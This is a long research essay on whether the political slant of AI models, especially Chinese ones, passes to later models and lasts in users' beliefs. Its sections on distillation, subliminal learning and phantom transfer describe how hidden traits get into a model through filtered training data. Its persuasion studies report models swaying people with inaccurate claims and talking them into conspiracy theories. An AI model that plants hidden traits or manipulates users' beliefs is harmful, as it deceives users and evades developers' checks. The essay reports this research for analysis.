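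Other audits may undercount evasion. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that simple measures can count an answer that changes the subject as compliance. It also found that when Chinese models refused a request in English, an automated search for other wordings recovered the great majority of answers. Rewording helps people who already know what they are looking for, but not those who accept the first reply.

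Models also refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal may have nothing to do with politics. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a request and asking again. If the model then answers, the political content probably caused the refusal.

Chinese models seem to be moving from refusal towards advocacy. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) contrasts DeepSeek's earlier silence on Tiananmen with new evidence that Chinese models subtly promote Beijing's views. China Media Project got Alibaba's Qwen3 to list its rules for answering questions about China, which included staying positive and avoiding criticism. For questions about Belgium or Kenya, the rules required neutrality, CEIAS reports. A model's description of its own rules can be wrong, but this one fits Qwen3's answers. The official limit on refusals encourages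 the shift towards advocacy. Alice seems to have changed in the same way.

### From answers to readers

None of these studies measured whether anyone believed what the models wrote. The researchers also chose the questions themselves or selected political ones, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user sees a slanted answer. Someone who uses Doubao for recipes and homework may go weeks without seeing one. Of the political requests in Chinese to ChatGPT that Waight and colleagues examined, half were for help producing text such as school essays and work documents, and only 30% were for information or opinions. Like the student with the history essay, people can hand in such texts without believing them.

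The effect of a refusal also depends on who asks. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a banned event may ask about it mostly to test the model, and learn little from a refusal. Someone who has never heard of the event could lose more, but wouldn't know to ask. A visible deletion might even make people suspicious. A student who sees a list of Nobel laureates vanish when it reaches the name "Liu" could want to know who Liu was.

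Audits also do not measure what an assistant replaces. Pan and Xu compare DeepSeek with GPT-4o, but a student in Chengdu would more likely have used Baidu's censored search engine, so she may lose very little when DeepSeek leaves something out. A student in Nairobi who uses DeepSeek because it is cheap could lose much more, since she could easily have found a fuller account elsewhere.

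## Whether later models and populations inherit the slant

Companies replace their models so often that a slant confined to one model would disappear within a year or two. DeepSeek released V3 in late 2024, and by 2026 researchers were testing V4 Pro. Unless a government makes developers teach its doctrine to each new model, the doctrine survives only if later models learn it from earlier ones, either directly or from text written by people who read the earlier models' answers.

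### From one model to the next

The simplest way for a later model to inherit a slant is for its developer to reuse old training examples. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says its reasoning model R1 learned partly from the same example answers as V3. If some of those answers gave the official position on Taiwan, R1 would have learned it too, even if nobody at DeepSeek was thinking about Taiwan at the time.

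Developers also train one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), which is called distillation. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 refused or answered with official phrases, leaving out any that American models treated as unsafe. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, using about 800,000 examples, censored their answers to only 0.15% to 0.30% of these questions.

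The researchers then distilled a model themselves, training a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. When they added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, the model censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. When they added only ten, it censored 82%. Its scores on maths and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the censorship.

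So a student model seems to inherit censorship mainly when its training examples contain it. A model trained on R1's answers probably picks up very little ideology if they are about algebra, but could pick up a lot if they are about history. The researchers counted only refusals and stock phrases, however, so the six smaller models may have picked up a milder slant that this count missed.

*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that a student model can keep its teacher's errors even with abundant data, because it learns to match the teacher and not the truth. This effect could also work against Beijing. The same paper mentions OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek used ChatGPT as a teacher, and if that is true, Chinese models may have inherited some American defaults.

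A trait can even pass from one model to another through training examples that never mention it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the lists. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. This worked only when the two models had started out the same or nearly the same, probably because when models share starting weights, training the second to produce the first's numbers also makes it more like the first in other ways.

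Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile in models that anyone can download. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common way to save money, but vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also generally faded when the hidden instructions in the test differed from those in training. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with matching instructions but in only 13% with no instructions, compared with 9% before training. Cloud and colleagues had found stronger effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

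This makes it unlikely that a doctrine would spread secretly from Chinese models to American ones, since the companies start from different weights. A firm that trains a downloaded Qwen model on Qwen's answers does start from the same weights, but it has already copied any slant in them.

Filtering can also fail after removing every explicit reference to a bias. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes recent work in which a bias still reached the student after such filtering, and no defence the researchers tried on the data reliably caught it. Jürß and Liò compared the examples with clean ones to guess the topic of the bias. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which teacher had written the examples and 0.46 when they didn't, which is the usual situation for a developer who collects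 text from the open web.

### Twenty generations of copies

A doctrine that survives one round of copying might still disappear after ten. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested repeated copying in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output. Every model started from the same original weights, so only the text could carry the trait forward.

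The trait usually weakened or stayed about the same. With enough examples, it could last at least 20 rounds. When the models wrote free-form documents, which are closer to pretraining text than chat answers are, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth generally made the models less coherent, and one optimistic series eventually produced almost nothing but lucky emojis.

Traits did grow reliably under a different procedure, in which each model continued from its predecessor's weights and was rewarded for resembling its predecessor more than it resembled the original model. A company that keeps updating one model to suit its users could end up doing something similar. Pressure from a regulator could have the same effect, but most regulators only want answers that meet their requirements and would have no reason to keep asking for more once they got them.

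The models and datasets were small, and none of the seven traits was a political doctrine. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied politics, using American political news and GPT-2, a model from 2019. According to Holistic AI's company summary, also titled *Bias Amplification*, GPT-2 leaned further right with each round of training on its own text, and three remedies failed to stop this. Roe and colleagues used much newer models, so their results are probably a better guide to current ones.

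Drift can weaken a trait of the original text as well as exaggerate it. In one experiment in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), toxic language became rarer over the rounds because the models wrote less of it than their training text contained. Similarly, if models avoid politics, successors trained on their output might avoid it even more.

A doctrine only has to stay the same to last, so 20 rounds without decay may be a reason for concern. However, these experiments added no other text to the training data, whereas real developers keep adding human writing. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that a measure of occupational gender bias generally grew when models learned from model-written text but stayed roughly level when they learned from human text. Human text may keep a slant from growing, but it can't remove one that human writing already contains.

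### Removing a slant by retraining

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer the questions it had been avoiding, and released the result as R1 1776. The company identified about 300 censored topics and used 40,000 prompts in several languages. It tested the model on more than 1,000 examples. On the model's download page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity calls it unbiased and accurate.

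The retraining worked well in English. R1 1776 didn't refuse or recite stock phrases on any of the 10,030 questions that Naseh and colleagues had collected. But when they compared 600 of its answers with answers they had managed to get from the original R1, one OpenAI model judged the original more accurate 58% of the time, and another did so 62.5% of the time. For example, R1 1776's answer about the dissident Qin Yongmin would have taught someone who had never heard of him more than a refusal, but it wrongly said that he had been a student leader in the Tiananmen protests.

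The retraining worked less well in Chinese, the language in which the censorship affects the most people. A tester known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests, such as writing an essay about China's internet censorship, and R1 1776 refused many of them in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana. The tester suspected that the retraining had not fully carried over to Chinese because so much of the Chinese text that models learn from is censored.

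Asking questions in a third language can help show why a model still refuses to answer. The website SpeechMap put 50 sensitive questions to Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish, according to China Media Project. There can't be much Chinese propaganda in Finnish, so a refusal in Finnish probably comes from something the developer did.

Retraining can also remove too much. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) tried to stop Gemma, a Google model, from repeating the narrative that NATO's expansion forced Russia into war with Ukraine. When asked why NATO had forced Russia into the war, the original model answered that Russia saw expansion as a threat. One retrained version replied, "Russia said they were, but Ukraine wasn't joining, nor planned to." This answer doesn't make much sense, and it leaves out Russia's argument, which a student writing about the war would still need to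 know.

Even a successful correction may not pass to the next model. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that when a teacher model was trained not to rely on misleading patterns, student models trained to imitate it often relied on those patterns more than the teacher did. The study wasn't about politics, but a developer who removes a slant should probably test for it again in every later model.

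### When people are part of the loop

People may carry a slant from one model to the next without noticing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) uses a mathematical model to study an assistant that learns from people who are also learning from it. A group of people want to estimate a quantity, such as how many died in a famine. In each round, everyone gets a new piece of imperfect evidence, and the assistant combines their current estimates and reports the result to all of them. They treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs from earlier rounds, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

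Let N − 1 be the number of people. The assistant gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the assistant's a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group becomes confident of a false answer if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which confidence multiplies each time it goes from the people to the assistant and back. If this factor is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth as new evidence comes in. If it is more than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. Errors from the first few rounds then decide the outcome, and later evidence can't correct them.

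With 100 people, the two weights only have to be slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues consider this a weak condition, but they acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The assistant would also have to give each person's opinion less weight. If it averaged everyone's confidence, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the condition would become λ₂ > 1. People would then have to trust the assistant more than themselves. Many might trust it that much about a distant famine, but fewer would about the price of bread.

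The researchers also ran a simulation in which copies of a small OpenAI model played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether a falling population is good for the young. In each round, the authority summarised everyone's views and the others updated their own. On every topic, opinion ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and the simulation included no new evidence. It shows that the loop can produce agreement among language models following these instructions, but it is weak evidence about people.

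The third part of the study used WildChat, a dataset of real conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They measured diversity mainly by how much of the tree separated two concepts picked at random. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

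If the loop was operating, diversity should have begun to fall faster whenever the site switched to a newer version trained on more recent human text. This happened at all three switches the researchers could study. But over the whole year, diversity on value-related subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

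The drops could have other causes. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people bring it more of the same kind of work. It may also refuse more political questions, which would discourage people from asking them. News events or an influx of new users around the same time could have had a similar effect, and with only three dates, coincidence is hard to rule out. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops and call the evidence preliminary. The data also record what people typed, and people who ask about fewer subjects haven't necessarily changed their views on them.

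Even if the explanation is right, the loop in this study strengthens beliefs that users already have, not beliefs that an authority chooses. A government could try to choose which belief grows by setting the assistant's first answers, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test that. If most users disagreed with those answers and said so, a model that learned from those users would move away from the government's doctrine.

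People who stop believing a state's doctrine may not say so. Models learn from what people write, which can differ a lot from what they think. A student who hands in a loyal history essay she doesn't believe still adds to the supply of loyal text, and if her school puts the best essays online, a later model may learn from hers. Such preference falsification could keep a doctrine in models after nearly everyone has stopped believing it.

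### How much difference a little correction makes

The numbers in this example are invented. Let d be the slant of the newest models and h the slant of the text people write, with 0 for no trace of the doctrine and 1 for complete agreement with it. Each generation of models takes half its slant from the previous generation and half from human text. Human text takes a tenth of its slant from models and keeps the rest:

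- new d = 0.5d + 0.5h
- new h = 0.1d + 0.9h

Suppose a government gets its doctrine fully into the first models, so that d = 1, and then stops intervening. People's writing starts with no slant, so h = 0. The last two columns of the table show what happens if outside sources, such as foreign newspapers, remove a further 5% of h each round, so 0.9h becomes 0.85h.

| Round | d, no correction | h, no correction | d, with correction | h, with correction |
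|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For the first five rounds, correction makes almost no difference, because most of the early decline comes from ordinary human text diluting the doctrine. Without correction, both slants then settle permanently at one sixth (about 0.17), whereas with correction they eventually halve about every 17 rounds. If a new generation of models appeared every year, each halving would take less than a human generation.

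The permanent sixth depends on the weights in each equation adding up to exactly 1, which would be very unlikely in practice. If people exaggerated a little, so that 0.9h became 0.95h, the slant would eventually double about every 17 rounds until it reached its limit. Qiu and colleagues' model has a similar threshold. Whether a slant persists or decays can therefore depend on small amounts of outside correction, and an audit of a single generation of models can't measure that correction.

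A government that keeps intervening can shift human text much further. If it resets every new model to d = 1, human text moves to 1 without correction and to 0.67 with it. Correction this weak could remove the slant left by a fallen regime, but could only reduce the slant imposed by one still in power.

### What supplies correction, and what blocks it

Foreign text is probably the most important source of correction for models. A Chinese developer that wants its model to be good at science and programming needs a lot of English text, and it is hard to remove all the politics from it. Caplan described a similar dilemma, in which closed states have to keep learning from freer ones. The developer can still train the model not to repeat the political content, but a later developer can undo that training, as Perplexity partly did. Facts that were never in the training text are much harder to restore.

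Filtering training data can help or hinder efforts to correct the slant, depending on who does it. A foreign developer can leave out known state media, although most of the copied Chinese text is on other sites. A Chinese developer can leave out foreign newspapers. Developers can also keep using text from before 2022, when chatbots had written hardly any of the web. Roe and colleagues cite research showing that mixing in real data can prevent the general decline in quality that occurs when models train on their own output. But real data also includes *People's Daily* editorials from 1995, so the mixture would have to include other points of view to correct the slant.

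Some doctrines are much easier to correct with facts than others. A model that has to forecast harvests will do badly if it relies on inflated official figures, so a ministry that needs good forecasts has a reason to give it the true ones. Models can also gain abilities without learning from people's opinions, for example by writing programs and checking whether they run, which Qiu and colleagues count among the forces against lock-in. But neither forecasting harvests nor running programs will show who fired first on the strikers in the grandfather's town. Claims about history and legitimacy lead to few testable predictions, so a doctrine made up mostly of such claims could survive in a model that was accurate about nearly everything else.

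Competition among AI models helps when the models differ. Fortune (2026) reports that ten commercial models varied widely in how often they refused researchers' requests for political criticism. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about Xi Jinping. Someone in Nairobi who got a refusal from one of these models could try another. In China, the same regulator oversees every public assistant, so switching helps only on subjects where the rules leave developers some choice.

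AI assistants may vary less than the number of brands suggests. If twenty companies build their assistants on the same two or three downloadable models, or train them on those models' outputs, a slant in those models can reach all twenty. Users who compared several of these assistants would find that they gave the same answer, and might take that as a sign that the answer was true.

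## Whether beliefs changed in conversation last

Even if a slant passes from one model to the next, it won't do much for a regime if users drop their new beliefs soon after they close the app. To measure how long such changes last, researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, have them talk to a model that argues for it, and ask again. A control group talks about something harmless or watches an unrelated video, and the difference between the groups is the effect of the conversation. Weeks or months later, the researchers repeat the question to see how much of the difference is left.

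### What remained weeks or months later

The first well-known result suggested that such effects hardly fade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against it for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

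Changes in political opinion have faded much faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the first experiment, talking to GPT-4o moved people about nine points on a 100-point scale, while reading a 200-word message moved them about six. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

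*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Those who had favoured the other candidate moved about two to four points out of 100 toward the model's candidate, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Stated voting intentions changed more in Canada and Poland, where people were six to ten percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a candidate if their model had supported that candidate instead of the opponent. The difference in the United States was two to three points. About a third of the American effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*,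 a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a video in an experiment on 5,198 Americans. Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case. The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 of this, or 57%, remained five weeks later. The video raised it by 0.35 points, and 0.20 remained. On this issue, the conversation had no larger or longer-lasting effect than the video.

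*Deep canvassing using AI* tested a gentler approach, in which a model had long, sympathetic conversations with people and encouraged them to see things from an immigrant's perspective. Among 1,111 American adults, this slightly reduced prejudice and increased support for pro-immigration policies. Five weeks later, the effects were 30–40% of their original size.

Two studies followed participants for longer. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 argue that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys, and questioned participants again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. According to the thesis's abstract, the change persisted at eighteen weeks. By then, people who had talked to the model were still about 0.3 points more favourable to kidney sales on a nine-point scale than before the conversation, compared with nearly 0.6 immediately afterwards.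 But the difference from the control group was no longer statistically significant at seven or eighteen weeks, so the study can't show that the conversation caused the remaining change.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and four world debating champions. The models moved opinions on British policies more than any of the human groups did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversation, 2,782 people rated the same policies again. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

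The 1.9 points could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 3.3, so the share left after ten months could be anywhere from 3% to 26%. In a separate experiment, a model was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

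| Subject of the conversation | Time until follow-up | Initial effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories people believed | two months | belief fell by about 20% | nearly all |
| British political issues, 2025 | one month | about 9 points out of 100 | 36–42% |
| Harris and Trump | one month | about 2 to 4 points out of 100 | about a third |
| College fees for immigrants | five weeks | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 57% |
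| Immigration, with a sympathetic model | five weeks | about 0.14 standard deviations | 30–40% |
| Sale of kidneys | eighteen weeks | nearly 0.6 points on a nine-point scale | unclear |
| British policies, 2026 | about ten months | 12.9 points out of 100 | 14% |

### What makes an effect last

There is good evidence about what increases the immediate effect. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models moved people 10.6 points when told to provide facts and evidence, and 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model information about the user added only about 0.4 points. This suggests that answering a person's objections, which a model can do without any prior information about that person, matters more than building a detailed profile.

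The 2026 study also suggests that facts make models more persuasive. The models made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, they made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than coached debaters. When Lin and colleagues told a model not to use facts, its effect on people's intention to vote for the Canadian candidate Pierre Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5, but leaving out facts made no clear difference to voting intentions for the other three candidates in Canada and Poland.

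It is much less clear that facts make an effect last. The teacher's video was a personal story, yet it kept as large a share of its effect as the chatbot's arguments did. The sympathetic conversations about immigration kept about as much of their effect as GPT-4o's political arguments. In Sheen's first experiment, stories were the only kind of argument whose effect was still detectable after seven weeks, though they didn't differ significantly from the other kinds. In a second experiment, people who vividly remembered talking to the model had changed their minds more, but remembering its argument accurately made no difference.

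For a regime, it also matters whether a change in opinion leads to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several researchers from the study of expert persuaders, found that the approaches that most changed attitudes were not those that most changed behaviour. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst at getting them to sign a petition. An assistant might therefore persuade citizens to approve of the government without making them more willing to defend it. The regime might still benefit, since it mostly needs them to stay at home when others protest.

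### From correcting false beliefs to instilling official ones

The conspiracy experiment is the most worrying result for anyone who fears lock-in, because the effect hardly faded. But the evidence supported the model's claims, and participants who later looked for more evidence would mostly have found that the model was right. People whom a model had persuaded about immigration went back to friends and newspapers that disagreed about it, which may be why less of that effect remained.

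If this explanation is correct, how long a changed belief lasts depends partly on what people hear after the conversation, and a government that censors the press has a lot of control over that. The granddaughter in the earlier example, whose assistant told her that the soldiers had only restored order, would find nothing on the domestic internet to contradict it. Her belief in the official account might then last as well as the corrected beliefs did in the conspiracy experiment. None of these studies controlled what people heard afterwards, so this is a guess.

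Models don't seem to need accurate claims to change someone's mind at first. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell when a model was making things up. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Costello and other researchers reported in 2026 that a model could talk people into conspiracy theories about as well as it could talk people out of them. But a second conversation, in which the model corrected what it had said, reversed the new beliefs. Belief in a doctrine that depends on false claims could probably be reversed in the same way, wherever people could still get a correction.

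Models also persuaded some opponents, unlike Nazi radio, which drove away listeners who weren't already anti-Semitic. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. However, the debaters had picked policies they expected to argue for successfully. A ministry can't always choose what it has to defend, and it might have to persuade people that food is cheap when they know the prices from shopping every week.

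### Dropouts, politeness and paid conversations

Follow-up surveys can only include people who come back. About two-thirds returned in Chen and colleagues' study and in the ten-month follow-up, and a little over half in Sheen's. If those who return differ from those who don't, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose a conversation moves everyone ten points. Half of them return with four points of the change left, and the other half don't return and have lost all of it. The survey would show that 40% of the effect remained, when the true figure was 20%.

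Dropout probably doesn't entirely explain the lasting effects, but it makes the exact percentages uncertain. Lin and colleagues still found evidence of a lasting effect when they assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original opinion. In the ten-month study, people who had talked to a model were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, and the models' advantage remained after several corrections for missing people.

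Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear, especially when they answer the same question twice within half an hour. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness could hardly explain an effect that is still there months later. That is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points were real, but some of the original 12.9 could still have been politeness. If five points were, the real effect was smaller, at 7.9 points, but more durable, because 24% of it survived instead of 14%.

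Participants in the 2026 study were paid to discuss politics with an assistant, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The average visit to Doubao lasts less than two minutes and may not involve politics. Chen and colleagues stress that a campaign first has to get people's attention, which is expensive, whereas laboratory studies have a guaranteed audience. A government whose citizens already use an assistant every day has solved most of that problem. It would still have to work its doctrine into conversations about other things, and this might have a much smaller effect than a direct argument.

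A model may not need instructions to persuade people. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that people's opinions shifted during spoken conversations with a model that had no such instructions, though the researchers measured only the immediate effect.

### A conversation every month

All the follow-up results so far concern one conversation on a given issue, or at most a few, while an assistant could return to the same doctrine for years. The earlier example of weekly use, in which a fading shift levelled off, works the same way with invented numbers closer to the one-month results. Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion ten points towards the doctrine, and 40% of whatever shift has built up remains a month later. If they have one such conversation every month, the shift is 10 points after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. It levels off at:

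10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

The change in belief falls to about 6.7 points between conversations, and the next conversation brings it back up. If the conversations stop, 6.7 points remain after one month, 2.7 after two, 1.1 after three and 0.4 after four.

This assumes that every conversation is as persuasive as the first, that new effects add to old ones, that old shifts fade at the same rate as recent ones, and that nothing else changes the person's opinion. A poll taken while people were still using the assistant couldn't distinguish a durable belief from one that depended on continued exposure, because support for the doctrine would look equally steady in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to interrupt the conversations for a few months and then poll people again.

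The ten-month study casts doubt on the assumption that the effect fades at a constant rate. If 40% of the effect had survived each month, the original 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point by the tenth month, but 1.9 points remained. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that most of a change fades quickly and a small part fades slowly or not at all.

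Suppose that 1.5 of the ten points are permanent and the rest fade a little faster than before, so that 40% of the ten points still remains after one month. The effect over a year depends on whether the permanent parts add up.

| Assumption | Shift just after the twelfth monthly conversation | Shift four months later, with no more conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The whole shift fades at the same rate | 16.7 points | 0.4 points |
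| Each conversation leaves a further 1.5 points for good | 30.0 points | 18.1 points |
| Only the first conversation leaves 1.5 points for good | 13.5 points | 1.6 points |

In the second row, a regime could lose control of the assistant after a year and people would still be 18 points closer to its doctrine, at least until something else changed their minds. We would expect the third row if people learned everything they could from the model the first time. All three rows fit a one-month result of 40%, so we can't tell from short follow-ups of single conversations which is closest to the truth.

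The few studies of repeated conversations don't settle it either. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italian adults talk to a model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. People's convictions generally changed little, though some people, such as those who trusted AI more, were more susceptible. This is a reason to doubt that effects add up over repeated conversations. But the study had no control group that didn't talk to a model, and the models weren't promoting a single doctrine. The chat window also offered users ready-made challenges to the model, including one that began "What you wrote is incorrect because", which a state assistant probably wouldn't do.

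*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) came closer to everyday use. Working with OpenAI, the researchers had people talk to AI every day for a month, randomly assigning them to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. However, they were studying whether people would come to prefer AI to other people, and didn't measure political beliefs. If a month of use does make people prefer an assistant to a friend, that preference could help a doctrine last without directly changing any belief, because people would hear fewer objections to the doctrine.

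Other recent studies add only a little. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed 47 people for about two weeks, too small a sample and too short a period to show much about entrenchment. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), people talked to animated characters about sustainable shopping. Two months later, those who had talked to a beluga whale differed most clearly from the control group, but only 287 of the 576 participants returned. The follow-up took place just before their second session, so it measured how long the effect of the first session lasted, not the effect of repeated sessions.

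### Years of use, children and life under a dictatorship

None of the experiments on political opinions followed people through years of using an assistant, and none studied children or people living under authoritarian rule. They studied adults in Britain, the United States, Canada, Poland and Italy, most of whom had signed up for online surveys. The longest follow-up was about ten months after a conversation. Some participants in the 2026 study had several conversations, but generally on different policies.

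The results could understate a state assistant's effect on beliefs. In these countries, people whose opinions had shifted went back to a public debate in which others disagreed with the model, and they could ask a different assistant. Under a dictatorship, schools and television would repeat what the assistant had said. People might also be afraid to discuss their doubts, so they would hear few objections.

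The results could also overstate it, because people under a dictatorship may have learned to distrust anything that sounds official. Or they might keep giving the approved answer out of caution, which is also a problem for the survey of Peking University students.

When a conversation's effect on an adult fades, their opinion mostly drifts back towards what they thought before. An eight-year-old who first hears of the shooting in the grandfather's town from an assistant has no earlier opinion to go back to. The share of a change that lasts would be the wrong measure for that child, because the assistant would have supplied the starting point. Nazi schooling left traces for five or six decades in people who had been children at the time, so results from adults may badly underestimate how long childhood use could matter. A better study would compare children who grew up with differently slanted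 assistants and question them again as adults. Assigning children to such assistants would be unethical, but researchers could use differences in when schools or regions adopted them, as Cantoni, Chen and colleagues did with Chinese textbooks.

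## Whether people discount propaganda when a machine delivers it

People often dismiss overt propaganda, meaning political messaging whose source and purpose they recognise, and an assistant can't have a lasting effect on people who dismiss what it tells them for the same reason. The laundering argument depends on people being less suspicious of the same message from an assistant, because a machine seems to have no stake in politics. But where the government regulates every assistant, people also have a reason to treat what assistants tell them as official messaging.

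### Propaganda that people recognise

Haifeng Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) tested how Chinese internet users reacted to some of the crudest official propaganda of the time. In April 2016, Huang randomly assigned 598 users to see one of three real pieces, or none. The first was an adoring poem about Xi Jinping by an editor at Xinhua, the state news agency. The second was an editorial attacking a property tycoon who had criticised Xi. The third was a report claiming that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with a television gala that people in China had widely mocked.

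Huang then asked for their opinions of the country and its government, and whether they would join a "collective walk", a well-known code word for a protest. On average, people who had seen propaganda rated the regime about 0.19 points lower on an index with a range of five points. But they were also less willing to protest, by about seven points out of 100. Huang's explanation is that crude propaganda demonstrates strength, because only a powerful state could impose such unconvincing messages on a whole society. Fear of answering honestly doesn't easily explain both results, since frightened people should have praised the government more.

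*Propaganda as Signaling*, an earlier article by Huang, reported a similar pattern among Chinese college students. Students with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but were more likely to think the regime was strong. This was only a correlation, and the better-controlled textbook study by Cantoni, Chen and colleagues did find a change in attitudes.

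Less crude material can persuade people in China. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed more than 6,800 people there real propaganda videos, including clips from television dramas. The videos made them more nationalistic, and the effect remained when it was measured again later. Pan and Shu tested news about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Official news persuaded people when it was highly credible but not when it was less so. A commentator people saw as independent had more influence than the official news, whether or not the information was credible. But if people thought a rival country was backing the commentator, the commentary backfired unless it was more credible than the official news.

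The speaker's apparent independence also mattered in *How Propaganda Moderates the Influence of Opinion Leaders on Social Media* (Huang, Wang and Shao, 2018), an experiment on 1,326 internet users in Beijing. Popular commentators could change people's views on policy, but lost this influence once people saw them as part of a propaganda campaign.

A persuasive message can also damage a government when it contradicts an earlier one. In December 2022, just after China abandoned zero-COVID, Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, showed 3,314 people excerpts from Xinhua reports. Reports in favour of reopening made people more likely to say they supported it, but didn't improve their opinion of how the government had handled the pandemic. Some people read a report citing experts and data in favour of zero-COVID, then one citing experts in favour of reopening. They rated the government's record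 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who had read about the planets instead. An assistant that cited expert evidence for official policy would cause the same damage after a reversal, if its users remembered or had saved its earlier answers.

### Whether people trust a machine more than a person

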